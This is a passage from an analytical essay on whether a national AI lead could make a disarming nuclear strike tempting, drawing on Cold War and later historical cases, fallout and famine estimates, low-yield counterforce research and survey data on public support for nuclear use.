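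A state whose AI lead is growing has little reason to strike early, because its plan should improve with time. A state that is far behind has more to fear from the future but lacks the means to disarm anyone. The temptation to strike is greatest for a state that leads now but expects to be overtaken. Fearon thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Waiting then looks terrible to both sides, and either might act on a plan it would have rejected before the crisis.

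The calculation treats every failure as equally bad. Suppose instead that there is a 90 per cent chance that no warhead arrives, a 9 per cent chance that one or two do, for a loss of 30, and a 1 per cent chance of a full disaster, for a loss of 100. Striking then has a slightly higher expected value than waiting, which is valued at 0, even though 90 per cent is below the original threshold. A leader who agreed with Bundy that losing one city would be a catastrophe would reject the figure of 30.

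It also leaves out the people the strike would kill in the other country, and every option besides striking and waiting, such as negotiating or making one's own forces harder to destroy. It doesn't count the value of being able to decide later, either. A leader who waits a month may learn that the rival's project has stalled, or that some of the launchers were decoys, and can usually still strike. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action, even when the result is the same. A president who expected to be judged that way might want more than 95 per cent confidence before ordering the strike.

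## When leaders considered disarming or preventive nuclear strikes

American presidents and their advisers have considered attacking a rival's nuclear forces or factories several times since 1945, and many of the records are now public. A preventive strike on a nuclear programme destroys plants and laboratories before they produce a weapon, so the victim has no nuclear weapon to retaliate with. A disarming strike destroys weapons that already exist, and the victim can retaliate with any that survive. A leader willing to order a preventive strike might refuse to order a disarming one.

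| Period | Possible attacker | Target | Nuclear weapons the target had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–49 | United States | Soviet Union | None |
| 1950–54 | United States | Soviet Union | A small but growing stockpile |
| 1961–63 | United States | Soviet Union | Hundreds of bombers and a growing missile force |
| 1963–64 | United States | China | None |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | A small arsenal |
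| 1994 | United States | North Korea | Perhaps enough plutonium for one or two bombs |
| 2017 | United States | North Korea | Estimates ranged from about 10 to 60 |

### The American monopoly

Some of the best-known advocates of using the American nuclear monopoly were civilians. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, and he acknowledged that the West might have to carry out the threat. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who advised the US government on weapons, thought war was inevitable and waiting would make it worse. According to his obituary in *Life* magazine, he asked why anyone who favoured bombing the Russians tomorrow wouldn't do it today.

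The military historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread and influenced planning after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans prided themselves on never striking first. The written record may therefore understate how many leaders took the idea seriously.

The US monopoly on the bomb didn't guarantee victory. According to the historian David Holloway, a committee set up by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people but would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could still have overrun Western Europe, and the Americans would then have had to liberate their allies or bomb them.

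The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August. In the following months, Paul Nitze of the State Department led the drafting of NSC 68, a secret review of American strategy. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, says he thought war had become considerably more likely since the previous autumn. NSC 68 predicted that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough to do the United States serious harm, but it still rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. Nitze's team doubted that bombing alone would make the Soviet government surrender or that a military victory would settle the ideological conflict. They also expected many Americans to find an unprovoked attack repugnant.

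In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviet Union could reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way missions or by smuggling bombs into harbours on merchant ships. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his speech. A few days later the air force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

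The historian Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) takes its title from a phrase used at the time for the American nuclear lead, which would lose its value as the Soviet stockpile grew. Trachtenberg found that preventive-war thinking was surprisingly common in Washington until late 1954, and that President Eisenhower was not immune to it. In a September 1953 memorandum, Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment it could choose.

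By the summer of 1954, Eisenhower was telling reporters that he wouldn't listen to anyone who seriously proposed a preventive war. He had asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left the area from the Elbe to Vladivostok starving and without a government. His administration formally rejected preventive war at the end of that year.

American policy ruled out preventive war but still allowed for pre-emptive strikes. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from growing stronger later, whereas a pre-emptive attack answers a strike that the attacker believes is about to happen. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) publishes declassified papers from the period, including a 1958 air force briefing by Colonel Brian Gunderson. He accepted that preventive war was ruled out but argued that the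 country didn't have to absorb a surprise attack before launching its own bombers. Pre-emption stayed in American war plans for decades.

### A first strike with 41 bombers

The American study of the period that came closest to a plan for a disarming strike was written during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had demanded a settlement over West Berlin by December. If Soviet forces cut off the city, American plans called for sending troops to reopen the route to it. If those troops lost, the next step was SIOP-62, the only nuclear war plan the United States had.

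Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working for Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought no president would be ready to carry out the full US plan for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. According to *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen 1961), the plan would send about 2,300 aircraft and missiles with about 3,400 weapons, and would kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population within three days. The attack would also be so large that the Soviet Union would see it coming and retaliate against American and European cities.

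Kaysen sketched a much smaller first strike, with 88 aim points: 46 bomber bases, 26 airfields from which bombers could continue to the United States, and 16 aim points at no more than eight missile sites. The first wave would attack the 62 aim points at the bomber bases and missile sites. This required 41 bombers, since 21 of them could each hit two nearby targets, or 55 if a quarter were lost on the way. They would cross the Soviet border at low altitude, scattered to avoid detection, and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes. He estimated that the attack would kill between 500,000 and a million Soviet citizens.

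The United States would hold back most of its force and tell Khrushchev that it would spare Soviet cities if he spared American ones. Kaysen was counting on this threat to keep Khrushchev from using any weapons the bombers missed.

He gave the raid only "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success" and acknowledged that it might miss some weapons. At the time, the United States could target only four of the eight possible missile sites. Soviet bombers might have moved to other bases or be in the air, and missile submarines might be at sea. Later attacks would have to cover about 25 more aim points, for shorter-range missiles that threatened Europe.

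Arithmetic supports his caution. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) cites evidence that SIOP planners wanted as much as a 97 per cent chance of destroying each of their first 200 targets. If each of Kaysen's 88 aim points had the same chance of being destroyed, and failures were independent, the chance of destroying all 88 would have been about 7 per cent. Kaysen estimated that the whole Soviet long-range force carried 1,000 to 2,000 megatons. If a twentieth of that had survived and reached American cities, the 50 to 100 megatons would have been enough to kill more than a fifth of Americans, according to later estimates that Glaser and Fetter cite.

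*New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) reports that Kennedy's military adviser, Maxwell Taylor, gave him a summary of the proposal. Kennedy then asked the military whether a limited first strike was feasible and whether an attack could leave out cities, China or Eastern Europe. On 20 September he met Thomas Power, the general in charge of the bombers. Power didn't believe the intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union had only about 20 launch pads for long-range missiles. He also advised that if nuclear war became inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key Soviet weapons.

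Kennedy asked how quickly the Soviets could launch. A week later he was told that fueled missiles with crews on alert needed five to ten minutes, while missiles on routine standby could take up to three hours. Kaysen's raid depended heavily on which state the missiles were in, because an alert crew could fire before the last bombs fell. The crews would probably have been on alert, since the raid was meant to follow a lost battle in Germany.

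The study appalled some of Kennedy's staff. Fred Kaplan, the journalist who first described it, reported that Kennedy's counsel, Ted Sorensen, told Kaysen he was crazy, and that another aide, Marcus Raskin, compared the work to planning the Nazi death camps. Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended SIOP-62 as better than any earlier plan and promised more flexibility in the next version. Burr reads this as a tacit rejection of Kaysen's idea, which left Kennedy with no alternative to the massive attack.

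Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October, so Kennedy never had to choose. The episode shows that Kennedy was interested in a disarming strike while hoping to avoid any use of nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence of what he would have done if Soviet troops had destroyed an American division.

Kaysen wrote that the choice might be between his raid and SIOP-62, rather than between his raid and doing nothing. A leader who believed that would accept a much worse plan than a leader who could stay at peace.

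### The advantage disappears

Kennedy's main source on what a nuclear war would do to both sides was the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small and very secret staff that reported to the National Security Council. He first heard its conclusions on 20 July 1961. The briefing assumed that the war would begin with a Soviet surprise attack in late 1963, and estimated that it would kill between 48 and 71 million Americans.

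Historians have disagreed about that meeting. James Galbraith, writing in The American Prospect (1994), described the briefing as an assessment of American plans for a first strike. He wrote that some air force and CIA leaders expected the United States to have a large enough missile lead by late 1963 for such a strike to succeed. The National Security Archive replies that Galbraith worked from a sketchy record and confused a study of a Soviet attack with a war plan. The summary declassified since then supports the archive, although it doesn't show what every general in the room hoped for.

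Over the next two years, the subcommittee did study American first strikes. In 1962 it imagined a war in Vietnam that spread to China and the Soviet Union by 1965. In one version the Soviet Union struck first, and in another the United States did, each believing that the other was about to attack. The subcommittee found that the "net balance" would favour the United States in both versions, with millions dead on each side. The net balance measured which country would be stronger after the war, so it could favour the United States even if most American cities were destroyed.

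A year later even that advantage had gone. The subcommittee concluded that in a full nuclear exchange between 1964 and 1968, neither country could avoid very severe damage and high casualties, even if the United States struck first. Four years earlier, its staff had warned that it would become questionable to assume the United States would prevail once the Soviet Union had long-range missiles.

General Leon Johnson, the subcommittee's director, briefed Kennedy on 12 September 1963. The president concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate" and that pre-emption no longer helped. The official estimate was that any window for a first strike that might have been expected in late 1963 had closed. Johnson thought the stalemate made nuclear war impossible as long as rational men were in charge. But Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, feared that if each side believed the other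 would never use nuclear weapons, one of them would eventually push too far.

The war plan still included an option to strike first on warning of a Soviet attack. The means and procedures for pre-emption remained in place despite the judgement that it would not be worthwhile.

### The plan to stop the Chinese bomb

China had no nuclear weapons in 1963, so attacking its programme carried far less risk than Kaysen's raid, and Kennedy took more interest in it. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) quotes William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, who remembered Kennedy musing about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's few nuclear plants. In January 1963 Bundy told the CIA that Kennedy considered a nuclear-armed China intolerable. Bundy later said this was all just talk, but Burr and Richelson found contingency plans, intelligence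 flights and secret approaches to two other governments.

Nitze, by then at the Pentagon, asked the Joint Chiefs how to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. In April they sent back a list of options that included propaganda, a blockade, sabotage, conventional air raids, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and the use of one tactical nuclear weapon on a Chinese target. Curtis LeMay, the air force general who signed the covering note, was known for favoring bombing, but he called overt force unrealistic because China might break any promise it made under duress. He also warned of escalation if the United States acted alone. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly surrendered.

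In July Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to ask Khrushchev whether he would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev brushed the subject aside and said nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed sending in commandos with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly that far inland without being shot down. He didn't want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba he had approved in 1961.

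By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for a conventional air attack. It needed so many flights that they suggested considering nuclear weapons instead, but civilian officials apparently ignored the suggestion.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was the most thorough opponent. In his first study, in 1963, he concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could destroy China and China couldn't reach the United States. He expected China's leaders to want the bomb mainly to deter an attack and to keep avoiding large risks.

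In April 1964 he examined four ways to attack the programme: American bombers, Taiwanese bombers, agents already in China, and Taiwanese saboteurs dropped by parachute. A team of 100 saboteurs could badly damage one plant but not destroy it, and hitting several plants at once would be hard to coordinate. Success might prevent India and Japan from seeking bombs of their own. But the United States might not know about all the plants, and even a successful attack would delay the programme by only four or five years, and China would rebuild underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia, and much of the world would see the attack as unprovoked aggression.

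Johnson was more right about the missing targets than he knew. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they thought they had found the reactor at Baotou, but that site made materials for nuclear fuel. The bomb's uranium came from a plant at Lanzhou, which had started producing highly enriched uranium in January 1964. American officials had judged the plant too small to produce weapons-grade material, and Johnson himself had said it might be impossible to complete. A raid on Baotou alone would not have stopped production of the uranium for the bomb.

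The CIA's analysts also got the timing wrong. In August 1964 they expected no test before the end of the year. On 15 October they predicted one some time in the next six to eight months, and China exploded its bomb the next day. The United States had spy planes, satellites and a few human sources, but it identified several of the main sites only in 1963 and 1964.

On 15 September, President Johnson and his advisers had decided that they would rather let China test its bomb than attack unprovoked and alone, though they would reconsider if war broke out for some other reason. They also agreed to approach Moscow once more, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that he took a Chinese bomb for granted. The 15 September decision came seven weeks before an election in which Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of peace, which probably weakened the case for bombing China. Burr and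 Richelson put most weight on his wish to avoid a war with China that could spread.

Some officials did not accept the planner's reassurance. George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, argued that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China. In 1965 Nitze, by then navy secretary, and other navy officials proposed sinking the first Chinese missile submarine on its maiden voyage. China didn't test-launch a missile from a submarine until the 1980s. Its behaviour after 1964 was much closer to Robert Johnson's forecast than to Kennedy's fears, and Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good.

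### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

Five years later the roles had reversed. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, and that August Moscow threatened action against China's nuclear forces. Over lunch in Washington, a Soviet diplomat asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union bombed Chinese nuclear sites. The Nixon administration signaled that it would be deeply concerned.

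By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and had a small number of weapons that could reach Soviet territory, though not all of the Soviet Union's large cities. A strike would have had to destroy these weapons as well as China's factories. The Soviet advantage was enormous, but a few Chinese bombers or missiles might have survived, and the Soviet Union would still have faced a hostile country of about 800 million people across a very long border.

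Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow meant the threat. It may have been a way to force China to negotiate, and the two governments did begin border talks in October. The episode shows that a nuclear power was willing to hint at a disarming strike, but without evidence of the Soviet leadership's deliberations, it is unclear how close Moscow came to launching one.

### North Korea

In 1994 North Korea removed fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon and could have extracted enough plutonium from the fuel for several bombs. William Perry, the US defense secretary, had a plan to destroy the site with conventional weapons. He was confident that the strike would work but thought it might lead to a wider war. Military advisers told President Clinton that a new Korean war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. Seoul is within range of North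 Korean artillery, and the South Korean government opposed an attack. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and obtained an offer to freeze the programme, which became a formal agreement that October.

By 2017 North Korea had a nuclear arsenal and had tested missiles that might reach the American mainland. Donald Trump threatened it with "fire and fury", and newspapers reported that officials were considering a limited strike to frighten its government. The archives are still closed, so outsiders can't say how serious this was. North Korea's arsenal was the smallest in the world and the American military had watched it for decades, but Rear Admiral Michael Dumont of the Joint Staff told members of Congress in a letter that only a ground invasion could locate and destroy, with complete certainty, every part of the nuclear programme.

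### Whether the restraint would last

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes that had not yet produced a weapon. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. All of these attacks used conventional weapons against countries that couldn't retaliate with nuclear ones. No country has tried to destroy another's whole nuclear arsenal. A strike on a rival's data centres would also use conventional weapons, but the rival might well have nuclear ones.

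This restraint is encouraging, but there have been very few cases. Suppose there have been four real opportunities for a disarming strike: the United States against the Soviet Union in the early 1950s and again in 1961, the Soviet Union against China in 1969, and the United States against North Korea in 2017. Even if each leader had a 50 per cent chance of attacking, there was about a 6 per cent chance that all four would hold back. The opportunities also differed greatly, and the United States may not have had one in 2017.

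No leader in these cases had a plan that promised near-certain success. Kaysen offered a fair probability of success, Perry could destroy a reactor but not prevent a war, and Dumont thought only an invasion would be certain to work. The leaders' caution therefore gives little evidence of what a president would do with a plan that looked 99 per cent reliable. Moral objections might have stopped such a plan, but this was never tested because the practical objections were always strong enough.

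One of those objections would still apply even if American technology improved greatly. The weaker side could usually retaliate against nearby American allies: Western Europe in 1950 and 1961, Taiwan in 1964, and South Korea in 1994 and 2017. An attacker with a near-perfect defence of its own cities would still have to protect its allies from artillery, short-range missiles and armies, or be willing to lose them.

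Leaders might not be as patient with a rival they expected to become dominant. Truman and Eisenhower could hope to contain the Soviet Union, and Robert Johnson could argue that a Chinese bomb would leave the balance of power much as it was. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence would have no such reassurance. Kennedy is the nearest precedent, since he thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable and pressed for action harder than Lyndon Johnson did. He formed that view before anyone in his government had comprehensively studied what a Chinese bomb would change.

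## Civilian deaths, fallout and climate effects as restraints on the attacker

Even a strike that prevented all retaliation could kill millions of civilians, drop fallout on the attacker's allies and perhaps ruin harvests around the world, including the attacker's own. Restraint that comes from these consequences, rather than from fear of retaliation, is called self-deterrence. Pimpale thinks AI could weaken it by making missiles accurate enough to destroy their targets with very small warheads, so that a strike would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

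### Why attacks on silos cause fallout

A warhead that explodes high in the air kills with blast, heat and fire. Its radioactive remains form tiny particles that mostly stay aloft until they have lost much of their radioactivity. When a warhead explodes near the ground, the fireball sucks in soil and mixes it with the bomb's remains, as Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack* explains. About ten minutes after the explosion, the mixture forms a cloud miles high, and the wind carries it away. The heavier particles fall within hours or days, while they are still dangerous.

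An attacker that targets silos with large warheads can't avoid causing fallout. To crush a silo built to withstand thousands of pounds per square inch (psi) of pressure, a large warhead has to explode so low that its fireball picks up soil.

Fallout decays quickly at first. Philippe and Stepanov (2023), in *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks*, use a standard approximation:

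dose rate ∝ t^(−1.2)

Here t is the time since the explosion. After seven hours the dose rate is about a tenth of what it was after one hour, and after two days it is about a hundredth. People who stay behind thick walls for the first few days therefore avoid much of the radiation.

### Estimates of the death toll

Early official estimates of deaths were low. In 1974 the US defense secretary, James Schlesinger, told senators that a Soviet attack on American missile silos might kill about 800,000 people. Critics pointed out that the attack he described was too light to destroy most of the silos, and the Defense Department's revised estimates went as high as 22 million. According to Scientific American's *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks*, the department's only known public discussion of the subject was in 1975.

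Other researchers then made their own calculations. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, published a study in 1979. Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel developed the first tools for such calculations outside government in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (1986). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, modelled an American attack on Russia in 2001. More recently, Sébastien Philippe of Princeton has simulated attacks on American and Chinese silos using the weather on each day of 2021. *Devastating potential impact on US population* (Scientific American, 2023) reports the results for the American silos.

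| Study | Attack | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Soviet strike on US silos | 2–20 million |
| Daugherty and colleagues | Half-megaton ground bursts on US silos | 0.1–0.2 million from blast, 2.2–14.9 million from fallout |
| Natural Resources Defense Council | About 1,300 US warheads on Russian nuclear forces | 8–12 million |
| Scientific American | Strike on US silos | 1–2 million from acute radiation |
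| Philippe and Stepanov | Two 300-kiloton ground bursts on each of 270 Chinese silos | 4.6 million on average, up to 13.9 million |

The ranges are wide because the result depends heavily on the wind and on how many people find shelter. Philippe and Stepanov's average for China rises from 4.6 to 17.9 million deaths if nobody shelters. About 70 per cent of the deaths result from strikes on one silo field, at Ordos, about 700 km west of Beijing. When the high-altitude wind blows towards the capital, as it often does in winter, about half of its 21 million people could die even if they had enough warning to shelter.

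An attacker could reduce the toll by choosing a day with favorable winds. But an attack on a day one standard deviation better than average would still kill about 2.5 million people, and the attacker's submarines, satellites and aircraft would have to be ready that day. Depending on the wind, fallout could also kill people in allied countries. With sheltering, fallout from strikes on the Chinese silos would kill about 6,000 South Koreans on average but 230,000 in the worst weather. The worst case for Japan is 178,000 deaths.

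These figures leave out cancers that develop later, as well as deaths from inhaling fallout or eating contaminated food. The amount of fallout could also be 0.3 to 2.4 times what Philippe and Stepanov assumed, depending on the warheads.

For the American study, Scientific American gives a much larger figure of a further 300 million people "at risk of lethal fallout", but this is not an estimate of deaths from one attack. It defines lethal fallout as at least 1,000 times the public's annual limit of one millisievert, or about one sievert. Philippe and Stepanov assume that about four times that dose would kill half the people exposed. The simulations also cover many different winds, and no single attack would expose everyone who is at risk on some day of the year.

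### What smaller warheads change

Lieber and Press (2017) argue that counterforce strikes no longer have to cause mass slaughter, because weapons have become more accurate. A small warhead can destroy a hardened target while exploding high enough to cause little fallout, but only if it explodes very close to the target. The Polaris missile of 1960 was too inaccurate for this. Sagan and Weiner (2021) note that half of its 600-kiloton warheads would have landed more than 1.1 miles from their targets. The modern B61-12 bomb lands within 100 feet of its target at least half the time, and at its lowest setting it reportedly has 2 per cent of the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb.

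Lieber and Press tested the idea by using Defense Department software to simulate two attacks on five imaginary hardened sites in North Korea. In the first, ten 455-kiloton warheads exploded at ground level, which would have killed millions of people across the Korean Peninsula. In the second, twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs exploded in the air. Both attacks had a better than 95 per cent chance of destroying each site. The small bombs left so little fallout that few people away from the sites would die, whichever way the wind blew. If the sites were outside cities, Lieber and Press expected the death toll to resemble that of a conventional operation.

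The reduction comes mostly from the lower yield. The twenty bombs had a combined yield of 6 kilotons, compared with 4,550 kilotons for the ten warheads. Exploding a large warhead slightly higher helps much less. Philippe and Stepanov calculate that new fuses, which can set off a 300-kiloton warhead up to 300 metres above a silo, would cut fallout by about half on average, and sometimes would not cut it at all. Planners might also want the second warhead to explode on the ground, because the first could change the terrain around the silo.

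The method also works less well against harder targets. According to Lieber and Press, the largest warhead that can destroy a target without causing much fallout is 50 kilotons for a missile shelter hardened to 1,000 psi, but only 0.35 kilotons for a 3,000-psi silo. If the limit kept falling at the same rate, it would be between one and two tonnes of TNT for the 10,000-psi silos that Philippe and Stepanov consider, comparable to the yield of a conventional bomb. A 0.3-kiloton nuclear weapon would then have to explode low enough to cause some fallout, though far less than a 300-kiloton one.

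### From five targets to a whole arsenal

Pimpale credits Lieber and Press with the finding about accuracy and then estimates that a counterforce strike could kill tens of thousands of people, which he considers "well within the range of wars nations are willing to start". Lieber and Press modelled five sites and do not give that figure for a large arsenal. In his longer essay, Pimpale assumes thousands of silos, garrisons and airfields, but does not calculate how deaths would scale up from five sites.

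For silos alone, his figure is plausible. Suppose an attacker dropped four 0.3-kiloton bombs on each of the 270 Chinese silos, as Lieber and Press did on each North Korean site. Fission produces most of the radioactivity, and the 1,080 bombs would release about 0.4 per cent as much fission energy as the attack that Philippe and Stepanov modelled. If deaths fell in proportion, the average death toll would drop from 4.6 million to about 18,000. The true number would probably be lower, because much of the fallout would be too thin to kill anyone quickly and the smaller clouds wouldn't reach the fast winds that blow towards Beijing.

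But that attack might not disarm China. With a 95 per cent chance of destroying each silo, it would leave 13 or 14 intact on average. If each bomb succeeded or failed independently of the others, reducing that average to one would take about eight bombs per silo, or 2,160 in all, more than the 1,770 warheads the United States now deploys.

The B61-12 has no rocket, so aircraft would have to deliver it, and China would have hours to notice them. A missile warhead of the same yield would need to land within 10 to 15 metres of its target about half the time. Lieber and Press put the equivalent figure for the current Minuteman III at about 120 metres. Pimpale considers this improvement highly plausible because much of the work is signal processing and software, which AI could automate.

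A smaller warhead must also land closer to its target. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, argue that attackers should prefer nuclear weapons to conventional ones because a near miss can still destroy the target, even when jamming or bad weather reduces accuracy. An attacker that chose a 0.3-kiloton warhead over a 455-kiloton one would lose most of this advantage, because the distance at which a warhead can destroy a target scales with the cube root of its yield and would be about eleven times shorter.

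Low-yield warheads are poorly suited to attacking moving launchers because they destroy a much smaller area. If a 455-kiloton warhead destroys trucks within 3 km, a 0.3-kiloton one destroys them within about 260 metres. Hitting a launcher whose last known position is 12 minutes old would then take about 2,100 warheads instead of 16. Because trucks are soft targets, the attacker could instead detonate large warheads high in the air, which would cause little fallout. Each explosion would still kill people and start fires over many square kilometres.

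Many other targets are close to cities. The Russian bomber base at Engels is next to a city of about 200,000 people, across the Volga from Saratov. Russia's Pacific missile submarines dock across a bay from Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky, and China's main missile submarine base is near the city of Sanya. The 1986 simulation that Pimpale cites estimated 4.2 to 6.7 million immediate deaths from attacks on American bomber bases, far more than the blast deaths at the silos.

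Small warheads could destroy parked bombers with far fewer deaths, but they could not destroy command bunkers hundreds of metres under a capital. An attacker would have to leave the bunkers alone and find another way to stop the people inside from giving orders. Pimpale's figure therefore applies only to a country caught by surprise, with its launchers in known garrisons and its bombers on the ground. It would be much too low for a strike on an alerted Russia or China with today's weapons.

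### Soot and harvests

Fires could kill far more people than fallout. Burning cities produce black soot. If heat from the fires and sunlight lifts the soot into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, it may stay for years. It would block sunlight, cool the surface and reduce rainfall, so crops would fail in countries that took no part in the war.

Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the resulting famine in *Nature Food* in 2022. In their smallest case, India and Pakistan explode 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons over each other's cities, putting 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. About 255 million people would have no food by the end of the second year. A war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes of soot could kill more than 5 billion. The estimates assume that international food trade stops, and they depend on how well people adapt, such as by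 eating crops now grown for animals.

Alan Robock and Brian Toon, two of the scientists behind this research, used the phrase "self-assured destruction" to mean that a country that launched a large nuclear attack could starve its own people even if the enemy never fired back. If they are right, a perfect disarming strike with large warheads might still be suicidal, and missile defence would not protect the attacker from the famine.

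Researchers disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to cool the climate. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a similar war between India and Pakistan, using an American suburb as the model city. They found that only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot would rise above the weather, too little for severe global cooling. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that the simulation covered only the first 40 minutes of the fire and that the suburb contained too little fuel; dense cities might burn very differently.

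The National Academies' 2025 assessment, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, divides its analysis into six stages, from the choice of weapons to the effects on society, and finds major uncertainties at every stage. It recommends that researchers systematically compare their models. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the assessment also called for more attention to the range of possible outcomes and less to extreme cases.

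A strike on silos should produce much less soot than one on cities, because deserts and wheat fields contain less to burn. If 1,000 small explosions each set fire to a square kilometre with one kilogram of fuel per square metre, and 1 per cent of the fuel became soot, they would produce 10,000 tonnes of it. That is 1/500 of the amount in Xia's smallest case, and little of it would reach the stratosphere.

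Bases near cities could change this. In the 1988 Scientific American study, about 100 of the targets on each side were neither silos nor facilities associated with them. If large warheads set fire to a city near each of those 100, the number of urban fires would match Xia's smallest case. Self-assured destruction is therefore a real possibility for an attacker with large warheads, but it is a weak objection to a strike that used small ones and avoided cities.

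### Would the deaths stop a leader?

Truman's decision in August 1945 is the clearest evidence that civilian deaths might restrain an attacker even without the threat of nuclear retaliation. Japan had no nuclear weapons, yet the day after the bombing of Nagasaki he refused to authorise a third bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *Should Nuclear Weapons Be Made Less Lethal?*, he disliked the idea of "killing all those kids". However, he had already allowed two bombs, and Japan was close to surrender.

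American planners later accepted far more deaths in SIOP-62, the war plan Kennedy inherited. The plan shows that a government can prepare such an attack for years, though no president had to decide whether to carry it out.

American officers now have legal grounds to object to some nuclear strikes. Since 2013 the US government has said that its nuclear plans must follow the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks aimed at civilians and attacks on military targets that would cause disproportionate civilian harm. Sagan and Weiner report that military lawyers review every nuclear war plan and that officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. John Hyten, then commander of US nuclear forces, said in 2017 that someone who carried out an unlawful order could go to prison for life.

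The same rules make a low-yield strike easier to justify. Sagan and Weiner argue that American forces must use conventional weapons or the smallest nuclear ones that will do the job, and that some counterforce attacks would be lawful if they saved enough American and allied lives. As accuracy improves, smaller weapons can do the job, and lawyers would have less reason to reject a plan over civilian deaths. They could still object that an unprovoked attack was illegal, a question Sagan and Weiner leave aside.

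Public opinion may be a weaker restraint than the phrase "nuclear taboo" suggests. In a survey experiment published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans whether to use nuclear or conventional weapons to destroy a terrorist laboratory in Syria that might be building a nuclear bomb. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of participants preferred the nuclear strike. That share was 39 per cent when conventional weapons had a 70 per cent chance of success, and just over half when they had a 45 per cent chance.

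In a 2017 experiment, Sagan and Valentino asked participants to imagine a war with Iran in which an invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers. About 56 per cent preferred to drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city and kill 100,000 civilians. When the number of civilian deaths rose to 2 million, support fell only to 48 per cent.

These results suggest that AI would weaken public restraint more by making success look likely than by reducing the death toll. They apply only imperfectly to a disarming strike. Neither imagined enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and in the Iranian scenario the strike was presented as a way to save soldiers in a war already under way. A president who attacked Russia or China in peacetime could not justify the attack that way.

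Lieber and Press argue that high casualties also restrain an attacker because a leader who expects a strike to kill millions expects the survivors to retaliate without limit if it fails. If the warheads were small or conventional, the attacker might hope that a victim whose cities were intact would show restraint, and that hope could tempt a leader to accept a less reliable plan. But after a strike with small nuclear warheads, the victim's commanders would see hundreds of nuclear explosions on their territory, and in the first few minutes they might not know how small the warheads were.

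## Whether the threat of a disarming strike would be enough to coerce

A government that would never order a disarming strike might still gain from being able to carry one out, because a rival that doubted its deterrent might back down in a crisis before anyone fired. The leading state would then avoid the casualties and much of the risk of a real strike, which makes coercion the least dangerous route from an AI lead to dominance.

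### Leverage without a strike

Lieber and Press (2006), in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, wrote that the United States gained "immense strategic benefits" from its ability to disarm the Soviet Union early in the Cold War, including a stronger bargaining position in the crises over Berlin. In a future crisis over Taiwan, they suggested, Chinese leaders who knew that their missiles were vulnerable might act more cautiously, because the missiles would not deter American intervention and a Chinese nuclear threat could provoke an American strike on the missiles.

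Pimpale expects a large AI lead to have a similar effect. The leading state could credibly threaten to win almost any war, and he thinks this leverage could change the global balance of power even if nobody used a nuclear weapon.

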